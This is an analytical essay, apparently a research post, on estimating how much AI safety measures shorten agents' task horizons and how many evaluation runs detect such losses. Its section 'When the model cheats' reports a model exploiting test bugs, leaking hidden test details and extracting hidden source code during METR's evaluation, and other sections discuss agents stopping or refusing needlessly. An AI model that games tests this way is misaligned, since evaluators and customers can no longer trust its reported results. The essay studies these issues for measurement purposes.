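METR attributes about 80 per cent of the speed-up to the use of AI in Anthropic's own research. If a developer does its research with the safety-trained model, any loss of reliability will therefore also delay its next model, which the formula doesn't account for. If the measure removed a tenth of the help that AI gives, progress would slow from 1.9 times the old pace to about 1.83, and the developer would fall another two weeks behind over a year. It could keep using the original model for internal work, but then the measure would protect only its customers.

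A delay calculated for one model may be wrong for the next. If a measure adds one error per thousand steps to every model, the delay on the fastest trend is 89 days for an agent that already makes one error per thousand steps, and 308 days for one that makes one error per ten thousand.

### Even odds or 80 per cent

The delay can also depend on how often a buyer needs the agent to succeed. When Claude Opus 4.5 came out, its 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes was the longest METR had recorded, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports. Its 80 per cent horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as those of older models, so a buyer who needed 80 per cent success had gained almost nothing. Over many models, though, METR finds very similar trends at the two levels, so the choice of level usually makes little difference to the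 doubling time on its tasks.

A loss of ability may matter more in ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents completed real research tasks on their own. From March to October, success rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. Both rates rose by a little over 3 percentage points a month, so a safety measure that lowered success rates by 3 points on this work would set OpenAI back about a month. Any test with a steady trend allows the same conversion from lost ability to delay, without estimating a time horizon, until scores get close to 100 per cent.

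We can estimate horizons from these four figures if we treat the tasks as three and six hours long and fit a METR-style curve to each month's pair. The 50 per cent horizon rises from about 54 minutes in March to 2 hours 20 minutes in October, doubling every five months. The 80 per cent horizon rises only from 13 minutes to 17, and at that pace would take about 19 months to double. Halving the horizon would therefore delay a buyer who needs 80 per cent reliability almost four times as long as one who needs 50 per cent.

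This calculation is very rough, because each curve is based on only two points and the 80 per cent horizons are far shorter than any of the tasks. But Naam also concludes that OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon on internal work grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's chart would suggest.

### When a shorter horizon costs money

A delay matters to developers, but a customer cares more about the cost of getting a job done. Suppose the customer checks every result and runs the agent again until one is right. If the attempts are independent, the average cost is

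cost per completed job = (cost of one attempt + cost of checking it) / chance of success.

In this example, a person costs $150 an hour, and an agent costs $15 for each hour the person would have needed. Checking the result takes the person a fifth of the time the job would, which adds $30 per hour of the job. An attempt and its check therefore cost $45, or 30 per cent of what the person would cost to do the job, so the agent is worth using if it succeeds more than 30 per cent of the time. The table compares an agent before and after a safety measure halves its time horizon, again using METR's average slope.

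| Length of job | Person | Agent with a 4-hour horizon | Agent with a 2-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | $75 | $26 | $29 |
| 1 hour | $150 | $59 | $70 |
| 2 hours | $300 | $139 | $180 |
| 4 hours | $600 | $360 | $508 |
| 8 hours | $1,200 | $1,016 | $1,555 |
| 16 hours | $2,400 | $3,110 | $5,076 |

The customer loses $3 on half-hour jobs and $148 on four-hour jobs. On eight-hour jobs, the weaker agent costs more than the person, so the customer goes back to the person and pays $184 extra. On 16-hour jobs, the customer loses nothing, because the original agent was already too expensive to use. A business that delegates only short jobs would hardly notice a halved horizon, so it would be a mistake to count its loss as four months of delay.

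The cost of checking strongly affects which jobs are worth delegating. At these prices, the longest job worth delegating is 10.6 hours before the safety measure and 5.3 hours after it. If a program could check the results for free, the agent would need to succeed only 10 per cent of the time, and the limits would rise to about 51 and 25 hours. OpenAI's success rates also varied by task, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 35 per cent for launching them and 25 per cent for writing the code that serves its models. If OpenAI's costs were like those in the example, a loss of 6 percentage points would mean the agent was no longer worth using to launch runs, but it would still clearly be worth using to monitor them.

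Retrying often works less well than the formula assumes, because an agent that fails a task once tends to fail it again. A more cautious customer lets the agent try once and gives the job to a person if it fails. The agent still has to succeed more than 30 per cent of the time to be worth using, but halving its horizon costs $87 instead of $148 on a four-hour job.

If a failed run also causes damage equal to the cost of having a person do the job, this cautious customer needs the agent to succeed 65 per cent of the time. If the damage is ten times that cost, the customer needs 94 per cent. Requiring 99 per cent makes sense only when the damage is about 70 times the cost of the job, as it might be for an agent with access to a company's only copy of its data. Developers should calculate how much a safety measure shortens the time horizon at the success rate their customers need, which for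 many customers won't be 50 per cent.

Customers can also compensate for a shorter horizon by checking the work more often. If an eight-hour job can be split into four two-hour pieces, and the customer checks each piece before the next begins, the original agent completes the job for $558 instead of $1,016. If a safety measure halves the agent's horizon, the customer can split the job into eight one-hour pieces, and it again costs $558. The only added burden is the inconvenience of four extra handovers. This doesn't help with work that can't be divided. METR deliberately chooses such tasks, so a horizon measured on its suite may overstate the loss on work that can be divided.

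METR has proposed a measure based on spending, called the "expenditure horizon". The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes it as the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement for the same cost. The agent is cheaper below that budget, and the person is cheaper above it. The calculation includes the cost of running the agent, computing power for experiments and human labour. It would therefore capture the cost of extra tokens, which an ordinary time horizon can miss.

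METR tested the expenditure horizon on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated that people spend about $2,500 on each 1 per cent gain in speed, though The Decoder reports that this figure is very uncertain. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run, and their expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 improved the speed by about 1 and 1.5 per cent, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. With gains this small, the metric could not yet detect a modest loss from safety training, and it cannot show any loss in a model whose horizon is already zero.

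### When the model cheats

All these estimates assume that a run scored as a success actually completed the task. That assumption was a problem when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. On one task, Sol's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated in the same harness.

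Sol's time horizon depended almost entirely on what METR did with those runs.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The lowest figure puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, and the highest, 270 hours, is nearly seven working weeks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three figures robust. Based on other benchmarks and the long-term trend, it believed Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, which makes 270 hours hard to believe as a measure of ability.

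Suppose OpenAI had trained Sol to make an honest attempt wherever it would have cheated, and the training had changed nothing else. If all those attempts failed, Sol's horizon would be 11.3 hours. An evaluator who had counted cheating as success would report a fall from over 270 hours, which is more than four and a half halvings and a delay of at least 13 months on the fastest trend or 29 on the slowest. One who had discarded the cheating runs would report a fall from 71 hours and a delay of about eight months. Under METR's usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, there would be no loss, and if some of the honest attempts succeeded, the training would appear to lengthen the horizon.

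METR's rule is the best of the three for a customer, who gains nothing from code that passes the tests by cheating and may be worse off for believing that it works. It is less suitable for measuring a loss of ability, because Sol may have been able to solve some of those tasks honestly, and the rule scores it as if it could not. If a safety measure stopped the cheating but also made the model more careless, honest successes on tasks where it used to cheat could offset the new errors and leave the horizon unchanged. The developer would then conclude that the measure had not reduced the model's ability, even though it had made the agent less reliable on all its other work.

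Undetected cheating creates the opposite error. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026), an unofficial summary, reports that a review of tasks longer than eight hours found at least 16 per cent of the recorded successes to be illegitimate. I have not confirmed that figure first-hand, but it illustrates the size of the effect.

Suppose an agent's recorded success rate at its horizon is 50 per cent, but 16 per cent of those successes are fake, so its honest rate is 42 per cent. Training that removed only the fake successes would appear to shorten the horizon by about 30 per cent, equivalent to losing 48 days of progress on the fastest trend.

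Researchers can reduce both errors by changing the test. METR believes that the prompts in the harness and the exact wording of the tasks affect how often models cheat. An evaluator could therefore close the known loopholes, tell both versions of the model which shortcuts are forbidden, and test them again. For each task length, the evaluator should report the shares of honest successes, honest failures and cheating runs. If the original model still cheats on the longest tasks, its honest ability there remains unknown, and the evaluator can give only a range for how much the safety measure shortens the time horizon.

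## How many runs it takes to detect a small loss

A developer can judge how much a shorter horizon matters only after measuring it, and chance affects every measurement. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two attempts by the model Qwen3-32B at the same bug fix, with settings that are supposed to remove randomness. The reasoning was identical for 93 tokens and then differed by a few words. One run then searched a single file, the other searched a whole directory, and only the second fixed the bug.

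One study ran twelve combinations of model, harness and settings ten times each on the full SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems. The best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. So if a safety-trained model scores two points lower than the original in one pass, the training may have had no effect.

### The sample-size formula

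Statistical power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers usually aim for 80 per cent and accept a 5 per cent chance of reporting a difference when there is none.

Suppose the original model succeeds with probability p₁ and the safety-trained version with probability p₂, and each makes n independent attempts. The standard error of the difference between their observed success rates, which is the typical size of its chance variation, is

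SE = √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n].

At the 5 per cent level, a difference is significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. To pass that threshold four times in five, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total. Squaring 2.80 gives 7.85, so each version needs

n = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)² attempts.

*Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives the same formula for comparing pass rates in two groups of students. The same calculation applies when safety researchers try to show that a measure works. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), it takes about 4,670 prompts per model to tell a harmful-response rate of 1 per cent from one of 0.5 per cent. None of the eight test suites it examined had 80 per cent power to detect that difference.

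### Counting runs and counting steps

The table applies the formula to agents with error rates of 0.1 and 0.2 per cent per step.

| Steps in each task | Success rates | Runs per version | Total steps per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% and 99.8% | 23,500 | 23,500 |
| 10 | 99.0% and 98.0% | 2,400 | 24,000 |
| 100 | 90.5% and 81.9% | 250 | 25,000 |
| 693 | 50.0% and 25.0% | 55 | 38,000 |
| 2,000 | 13.5% and 1.8% | 78 | 156,000 |
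| 5,000 | 0.7% and 0.0% | 1,200 | 6,000,000 |

Testing on long tasks takes fewer runs than testing on single steps, but more computation. Either way, researchers need to observe about 70 errors in total to compare the two error rates. The one-step tests produce about 24 errors from the original model and 47 from the other. With 693-step tasks, about 28 runs of the original model and 41 of the other fail. The long tasks use more steps in total because the agents keep working after a fatal error, when nothing they do can change the result. Each step also tends to take more computation, because the model has a longer history to process.

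The better reason to use long tasks is that tests of isolated steps miss any loss in the agent's ability to repair its errors. Tasks of around 1,000 steps, which the original completes 37 per cent of the time, need the fewest runs, about 51 per version. Researchers who don't know the original's horizon in advance are better off choosing tasks that are slightly too long, because tasks of twice the horizon need only 55 runs, while tasks of half the horizon need 84.

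The formula assumes that chance variation follows a bell curve, which is a less reliable assumption for samples this small. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that such calculations give poor estimates of uncertainty on small benchmarks. With a correction for small samples, the formula gives 66 runs instead of 55.

Small effects take far more runs to detect. If the safety measure raises the error rate by only a tenth, from 0.1 to 0.11 per cent, each version needs about 3,000 runs even at the best length, which adds up to nearly three million steps.

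### What a 500-task benchmark can detect

Suppose a benchmark has 500 tasks, and the original model completes about 80 per cent of them. If researchers compare only the two overall scores, the smallest difference they can detect with 80 per cent power is

2.80 × √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 500) = 7.1 percentage points.

A drop in success from 80 to 73 per cent shortens the horizon by 29 per cent if the error rate is constant, and by 37 per cent on METR's curve with its average slope. If the safety measure really lowers success by two points, which shortens the horizon by 10 to 13 per cent, the comparison has only a 12 per cent chance of finding a significant difference.

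Such a test overstates any small loss it detects. The observed gap has to reach about five points to be significant, so researchers who detect a true loss of two points will report a loss of about five points or more.

More elaborate benchmarks face the same limits. *Beyond pass@1* ran each model about 300 times in each band of task lengths, and its 95 per cent intervals still extend 4 to 10 points on either side of most estimates. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compared coding agents using three runs of each. When it compared two agents on the same model, the weaker one came out ahead in 28 to 44 per cent of the possible draws. The paper recommends planning an experiment around the smallest difference that would change a decision.

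### Running both versions on the same tasks

Researchers can detect a small loss with fewer runs by giving both versions the same tasks and comparing the results task by task. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) does this with McNemar's test (1947), which ignores tasks that both versions solve or both fail. If the versions are equally good, each should solve about half of the remaining tasks.

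In an invented example, the original model solves 400 of 500 tasks and the safety-trained version solves 382. Comparing the two scores gives a p-value of about 0.17, meaning that equally good versions would produce a gap at least this large about 17 per cent of the time. Suppose the original alone solved 40 of the tasks and the safety-trained version alone solved 22. If each version were equally likely to be the one that solved each of those 62 tasks, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 3 per cent of the time, so comparing the same results task by task gives significant evidence of a loss.

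Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for planning a paired comparison. If δ is the difference to detect and each version attempts every task K times, the number of tasks needed is

n = 7.85 × (ω² + σ₁²/K + σ₂²/K) / δ².

The terms σ₁² and σ₂² are the average variance between repeated runs of each version on the same task. The term ω² describes how much the true difference between the versions varies from task to task. It is zero if the safety measure lowers success by the same amount on every task, and large if the measure makes the agent fail some tasks and doesn't affect the rest.

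More repeats reduce only the variation between runs. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate from the median variation they observed that each agent needs two passes through their 500 tasks to detect a difference of five points, nine for two points and 36 (18,000 attempts) for one point. These figures treat the 500 tasks as fixed, so they leave out ω². If a safety measure makes an agent fail 2 per cent of tasks every time and has no other effect, ω² is about 0.02. By Miller's formula, detecting the average loss then takes at least 385 different tasks, however often the agents repeat them.

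A new task therefore helps more in detecting a small loss than another attempt at an old one. In one of Miller's examples, answering 198 questions ten times each instead of once lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. By the same formula, answering 1,980 different questions once each would lower it to 4.2. But long tasks are expensive to write and to time, while repeats need only computing power. Repeats should also help more than in Miller's example when the two models are versions of one another, because ω² is probably smaller.

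Kübler and colleagues recommend dropping tasks on which the two versions are unlikely to disagree, because those tasks provide very little information. They removed almost half of one benchmark while keeping most of the informative questions. A test of a safety measure should still include some easy tasks, because a measure that makes an agent refuse harmless requests may cause failures on tasks that the original version always completes.

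Lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words, is a poor way to reduce noise. Miller advises against it because it changes the model's behaviour, and Bjarnason and colleagues found that scores varied at least as much at a temperature of zero.

### Related tasks

The formulas assume that tasks are independent, but an agent that misunderstands a software project may fail all ten tasks drawn from it. Miller found that accounting for this kind of clustering tripled the standard error on a reading test with several questions about each passage.

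When tasks come in groups of m and results within a group have correlation ρ, the effective number of tasks is the actual number divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. In a paired comparison, ρ is the correlation between the differences in score. If 500 tasks come from 50 projects, with 10 tasks in each, and ρ is 0.2, they provide as much information as about 179 independent tasks. Safety measures could easily produce clustered losses. For example, a model that becomes more cautious about anything related to security might do worse on every task in a few projects and no worse on the rest.

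The outcomes of steps in the same run are also correlated. In figures that Wang and colleagues cite, GPT-4's attempts to edit a file eventually succeeded 90.5 per cent of the time, but only 57.2 per cent after one failed edit. Counting every failed edit as independent evidence would therefore overstate how precisely we know the error rate.

### Recording the first failure

Researchers can avoid counting these follow-on errors by recording only the step at which each run first fails, then analysing those steps as medical researchers analyse survival times. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) applies this method to episodes of up to 20 steps. The event it records is an agent's first "claim", an action that ended the episode. If an agent never made a claim, the researchers knew only that the event had not happened by step 20. Statisticians call such a run censored, and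 it is still evidence that the agent reached step 20 without the event.

The paper estimates the chance of the event at each step with a regression. For a test of a safety measure, the equation would be

log-odds of first failing at step t = αₜ + βx,

where x is 1 for the safety-trained version and 0 for the original. The terms αₜ allow the risk to rise or fall during the run, so researchers don't have to assume a constant error rate. If failures are rare at any one step, e to the power β is very nearly the ratio of the two hazard rates. A value of 2 means that the measure has doubled the risk.

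This method helps most on tasks that are too long for a pass-or-fail test. For the error rates in the table, both methods need about 55 runs per version at 693 steps. At 2,000 steps this method needs about 36 runs instead of 78, and at 5,000 steps about 33 instead of 1,200. Nearly every run fails at 5,000 steps, but the original version typically gets twice as far as the other before failing. Researchers who can spot a fatal error as it happens can also save steps by stopping the run there.

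In a survival analysis of agent runs, the event should be the first error that the agent never repairs. Researchers also have to check why runs end early. If the safety-trained version uses more tokens and reaches the token limit more often, treating those runs as censored would hide part of the loss.

### When the labels are wrong

Deciding where a run failed requires judgement, and a few wrong labels can hide a small effect. Suppose a safety measure doubles the true error rate from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent of steps, and an AI judge mistakes 1 per cent of good steps for errors. The measured rates would then be about 1.1 and 1.2 per cent, an increase of only 9 per cent. A test of single steps would need about 182,000 steps per version instead of 23,500, and most of the recorded first failures would be false alarms.

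Adding more runs solves this problem only if the judge makes the same mistakes with both versions. A safety-trained agent may ask more questions or explain itself differently. If these differences made the judge just 0.1 percentage points more likely to mark its good steps as errors, researchers would wrongly conclude that the true error rate had doubled. Researchers should therefore hide from the judge which version produced a run, and people should check a random sample of labels from each version.

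*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) uses a more objective method, which restarts the agent from different points in a failed run and measures how often it succeeds from each. The decisive step is where that success rate collapses. In 47 failed coding runs of 40 to 100 steps, the decisive step came a median of 28 per cent of the way through. Seven of the runs showed no explicit sign of failure after the agent first edited the code, so a judge looking for error messages would have missed them. The method takes a lot of computation, though, because some points needed at least 32 restarts.

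It is usually easier to tell whether the finished work passes, so that should remain the main result. The scoring program still needs checking. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) changed only the rule for extracting answers from a model's text, and the model's measured accuracy on maths problems rose from 23 to 57 per cent.

### Showing that a loss is small

A test with few enough tasks will hardly ever find a significant difference, whatever effect a safety measure has. A finding of "no significant difference" is therefore not enough to show that the measure does not reduce reliability. Treating such a finding as proof of no loss is a common mistake in medicine too. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* reviewed 16 articles on remote healthcare and found that in seven of them, researchers had tested for a difference, found no significant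 one, and claimed that the remote service was no worse.

A non-inferiority test assumes that the loss is at least as large as some margin and checks whether the data rule that out. To pass, the whole confidence interval for the loss must lie below the margin (Cuzick and Sasieni, 2022, *Interpreting the results of noninferiority trials*). If the margin is five points and the interval runs from −1 to 4, the safety measure passes. If the interval runs from −1 to 7, the loss could be zero or unacceptably large, and the researchers need more data.

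The margin is the largest loss the developer would accept, and the developer must set it before seeing the results. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) used a margin of three points on 542 coding tasks but acknowledges that the margin was set after the results were known. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original and found none with a numerical margin set in advance.

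The same loss of horizon lowers scores by a different number of points on each test, so the developer should choose the margin as a share of the horizon and then convert it into points for the tasks in the test.

For a paired test with a 5 per cent chance of wrongly passing a measure, and an 80 per cent chance of passing one that causes no loss, the number of paired runs is

n = 6.18 × d / m²,

where m is the margin and d is the share of paired runs in which the versions get different results. Near the horizon, d might be about one in six. GPT-5 had mixed results on about a third of METR's tasks at that length, and if its chance on each was even, two runs would disagree on half of them. The table uses this figure and METR's average slope.

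| Largest acceptable loss of horizon | Drop in success at the old horizon | Paired runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.3 points | 2,000 |
| 25% | 6.2 points | 270 |
| 50% | 14.6 points | 50 |

A measure that causes a real loss of half the margin, in percentage points, needs about four times as many runs to have the same chance of passing the test as one that causes no loss.

Singh uses the same formula to plan tests of equivalence, which must rule out a gain as well as a loss. In one comparison of two compressed models on 1,000 maths problems, 9.1 per cent of answers went from right to wrong and 8.5 per cent from wrong to right, so the scores differed by 0.6 points. Singh calculates that showing equivalence within two points would take 2,730 problems. That is probably too few, because the formula gives an 80 per cent chance of success in each direction and therefore only 60 per cent for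 both. An 80 per cent chance of success in both would take about 3,800 problems.

### A trial on a small model

Before applying a safety measure to its largest model, a developer could test it on small ones. Suppose the developer would accept losing up to a quarter of the horizon. It trains five pairs of small models, giving both models in a pair the same starting point, data and computing power, and uses the safety measure on only one of them. It needs more than one pair because two training runs can produce different models by chance. Singh found that changing the random sample of text used for compression reversed the ranking of two methods in five of eight comparisons.

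The developer then writes 100 unrelated tasks, each in three lengths: a quarter of the small model's horizon, the full horizon and twice the horizon. It finds the right lengths with pilot runs, which it discards before the trial. Every model attempts each task twice at each length, in the same harness and with the same token limit. That makes 600 runs per model and 6,000 in all. The runs in *Beyond pass@1* cost about half a cent each. At that price, the whole test would cost about $30, far less than the training.

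The main result is the average difference in success within the pairs. On METR's curve, losing a quarter of the horizon would lower success by about 5.5 points, averaged over the three lengths. How precisely the trial can measure the difference depends on several kinds of variation, and the figures here are guesses that a pilot should replace:

- Two runs of the same version disagree on one task in six, which contributes 0.75 points to the standard error.
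- The measure's effect varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 10 points, which contributes 1 point.
- Luck in training shifts the difference within a pair by 2 points, which contributes 0.9 points.

The combined standard error is about 1.5 points. With only five pairs, the upper limit on the loss is about 3.3 points above the observed loss, so the measure passes if the observed loss is about 2 points or less. If the measure causes no loss, it will pass roughly nine times in ten.

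The developer should write down the margin, the scoring rules and the planned power before the trial starts. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) did this for a comparison on 527 maths problems. It calculated in advance that, after allowing for its other comparisons, the test had only a 19 per cent chance of confirming that there was no difference, even if there truly was none. Readers could therefore expect an inconclusive result.

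Alongside the main result, the developer should report success at each length, token use, refusals and the step of first failure. A measure could pass on average and still cause a serious loss at the longest length. The developer can also check the analysis by comparing the original models from different pairs. These models differ only through randomness in training, so if the analysis often finds significant differences between them, it is underestimating the noise.

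Passing this trial would be weak evidence about a much larger model. Suppose the small model makes one unrepaired error per hundred steps. It would lose a quarter of its horizon if it made about 3.3 more errors per thousand steps. If the measure caused the same increase in a large model that makes only one error per thousand steps, the large model would lose 77 per cent of its horizon. To rule out even a halving of the large model's horizon, the small trial would need a margin of about 9 per cent, and four or five times as many tasks and training pairs.

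Large models may also fail in ways that small ones don't. *Beyond pass@1* found that "meltdowns", in which an agent's tool use suddenly becomes disorganised, were most common in the strongest models, at up to 19 per cent of runs. The paper attributes this to those models' more ambitious plans. Tests on a small model that never gets far enough to attempt such plans can't show whether a safety measure makes meltdowns more likely.

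Repeating the trial at two or three model sizes would show whether the safety measure adds fewer errors per step as models improve. The developer would still have to test the large model, but could save most of the expense by making two copies of it late in training and using the safety measure on only one. This would miss any effect that builds up from the beginning of training.

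## How safety measures lower reliability, and what has been measured

A trial like this would show a developer how much a safety measure shortens the agent's horizon, but not why. The agent may do its ordinary work slightly worse. It may also refuse or stop when nothing is wrong, take more steps to do the same job, or fix fewer of its mistakes. Each problem needs a different remedy, and some don't show up in the tests developers usually run.

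Adding one term to the recovery formula covers all four. If the agent also has a small probability q at each step of stopping for no good reason, which ends the run, its chance of completing a task of n steps is about

exp(−n × [ε(1 − r) + q]).

Weaker skill raises the error rate ε, needless stops raise q, extra steps raise n, and weaker recovery lowers the recovery rate r. The table starts from the agent in the earlier recovery example, which repairs nine in ten of its errors and has a 50 per cent horizon of 693 steps. Each change in the table shortens that horizon by 9 per cent, to 630 steps, counted as the steps the original agent would need for the same task.

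| Route | Change that costs 9% of the horizon | Success on isolated steps |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker skill | 11 errors per thousand steps instead of 10 | Falls from 99.0% to 98.9% |
| Needless stops | One per 10,000 steps | Falls from 99.0% to 98.99% |
| Extra steps | One more for every ten | No change |
| Weaker recovery | Repairs 89% of errors instead of 90% | No change |

Extra steps lower reliability because each one is another chance to fail. Lengthening a task from 100 steps to 110 at the same error rate adds as much total risk as raising the error rate by 10 per cent over 100 steps. An agent that completed half its tasks at 100 steps would complete 47 per cent at 110. A check that adds a tenth to the number of steps therefore improves reliability only if it cuts the risk per step by more than about 9 per cent. This assumes that the extra steps are as risky as the rest. Many checks should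 reduce reliability by less than this calculation implies, because rereading a file, for example, is safer than editing one.

Needless stops have to be very rare because the agent can't repair a run that has ended. If the agent stops to ask a question and someone answers it, the task is only delayed, but if the user has left the agent running overnight, the night's work is lost.

### Tests with single questions

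*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) credits Lin and colleagues with the first thorough study of the alignment tax. They found that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's preferences between answers, made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and general questions. Of the remedies they tried, model merging, or averaging the weights of different models, worked best, but a slight loss remained. According to Young's *What Is the Alignment Tax?* (2026), Ouyang and colleagues had reported only "minimal regressions" on language tasks in 2022. All of these tests used tasks with a single answer, so they couldn't show whether losses compound over many steps.

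Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, found much larger losses in reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They trained s1.1-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses. They used two datasets: DirectRefusal, in which every response is a short, fixed thought followed by a refusal, and SafeChain, which contains long reasoning.

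| s1.1-32B | AIME24 (maths) | GPQA (science) | MATH500 (maths) | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training with DirectRefusal took ten minutes on eight processors and left the model worse at reasoning than the ordinary model it was built from, which averaged 40.8 per cent. A developer would notice a loss this large on almost any test. The loss also came from one crude kind of training, which taught the model only how to respond to harmful questions.

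The smallest loss in the study was on another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, whose GPQA score SafeChain lowered by 1.01 percentage points, or two questions out of 198. Chance could easily explain that. If the loss is real, the GPQA result fits two possibilities equally well. SafeChain may make all the model's mistakes about 2 per cent more common, which would also shorten an agent's horizon by about 2 per cent. Or it may add one mistake per hundred steps, whatever the step, which would halve the horizon of an agent that is 99 per cent reliable on each step.

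Huang and colleagues suspect that the loss was small because a DeepSeek model wrote the SafeChain data, so the examples resembled what the model being trained would have produced anyway. The length of the reasoning in the examples may matter too, but the evidence conflicts. SafeChain's long reasoning caused a smaller loss than DirectRefusal's short thoughts, though it also prevented fewer harmful answers. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites another study in which shorter reasoning gave the better trade-off.

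A safety measure can reduce a model's ability without making it safer. SafeChain lowered the GPQA score of a third model, LIMO32B, by 8 points, while the model's rate of harmful answers rose from 29.5 to 30.5 per cent.

*SAVeR$^2$* (2026), a recent attempt to avoid the tax, measures it only as lost reasoning performance. A model whose reasoning score holds steady would therefore show no tax, even if it now takes twice as many steps to finish a job or no longer detects its mistakes.

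### A safety-trained agent

In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, Sun, Liu and Weng (2026) report one of the few comparisons of an agent's performance before and after safety training. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, for safety. Its success rate fell very little on an easier test. On API-Bank, a set of 207 tasks scored by comparing the model's tool calls with the correct ones, it fell from 85.6 to 64.8 per cent, and on BFCL Multi-Turn, whose 200 tasks each require several actions in sequence, from 64 to 17 per cent.

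Compounding would produce this pattern, but it doesn't fully explain the results. In the constant-error formula, the fall on API-Bank means that the total risk of failure per task became 2.8 times as high. The same increase on BFCL would have lowered success from 64 to 29 per cent, but success fell to 17 per cent. The safety-trained model may have been worse at recovering from errors or had more trouble with the kinds of step that BFCL requires. The benchmarks differ in too many ways to tell.

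The loss was about the same whether the agent had already completed twenty tasks in the session or none, which suggests only that a longer history did not make the damage worse. This is weaker evidence against compounding than it seems, because the earlier tasks were separate requests, so a mistake in one didn't spoil the next.

Sun and colleagues found that agents are least safe at the start of a session. Instead of fine-tuning, they suggest giving an agent five to ten ordinary tasks before it might meet a harmful request. The untuned Qwen3-4B acted safely on 44 per cent of harmful requests at the start and 72 per cent after twenty ordinary tasks, and they report no loss of ability on BFCL or API-Bank. The extra steps do not affect the job's reliability because they are finished before it begins.

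Lost ability can also make an agent look safer than it is, since an agent that can't finish a harmful task does no harm. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer for up to 50 steps per task, acknowledges this problem with one of its safety scores, which records whether the agent avoided the harmful outcome and so can't separate a safe completion from a refusal or a failure. The study's training data should at least discourage needless refusals, since it includes 460 runs in which the agent recognised a risk and still finished the job safely, and only 81 refusals.

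### Checking each action

Developers can also leave the model unchanged and check its actions as it works. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this on agents that handle airline bookings and shop orders for simulated customers. In the version with the most thorough checks, the model planned its next move and proposed an action. Another call to the same model then compared the action with the company's policy and could block it. The agent had up to three attempts to propose an acceptable action.

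| Agent and task | Model calls with checks | Tokens with checks | Success without checks | Success with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 2.2 times | 2.8 times | 22.7% | 23.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 2.0 times | 2.6 times | 21.2% | 21.5% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 1.7 times | 2.2 times | 28.7% | 25.3% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 1.6 times | 2.0 times | 4.9% | 5.5% |

The checks lengthened the agents' records and more than doubled the computation in most cases, but total success hardly changed. If each extra call had been as risky as an ordinary step, GPT-OSS-20B's success on airline tasks would have dropped to about 4 per cent. So the planning and checking calls must either have carried little risk or prevented about as many failures as they caused.

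A tighter limit on conversation length would have made the checks look more harmful to task completion. Within five exchanges with the customer, GPT-OSS-20B had completed 16.0 per cent of the airline tasks without checks and 9.3 per cent with them. By the fifteenth exchange, the last one allowed, the difference had almost disappeared.

Sah and colleagues emphasise that agents rarely succeeded after a blocked action. They put the recovery rate at 21 per cent at best and near zero on harder retail tasks, though a few of their detailed figures are higher. Their rate is the share of runs that succeeded despite at least one block or tool error, whereas r is the share of errors that an agent repairs. These agents completed only about a fifth of their tasks to begin with. Across all the runs with planning and checks, success was 21.3 per cent when nothing went wrong, 18.7 per cent when the checker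 had blocked something, 13.1 per cent after a tool error and 7.7 per cent when both had happened. Difficult tasks probably cause more blocks and more tool errors, so some of these runs would have failed anyway.

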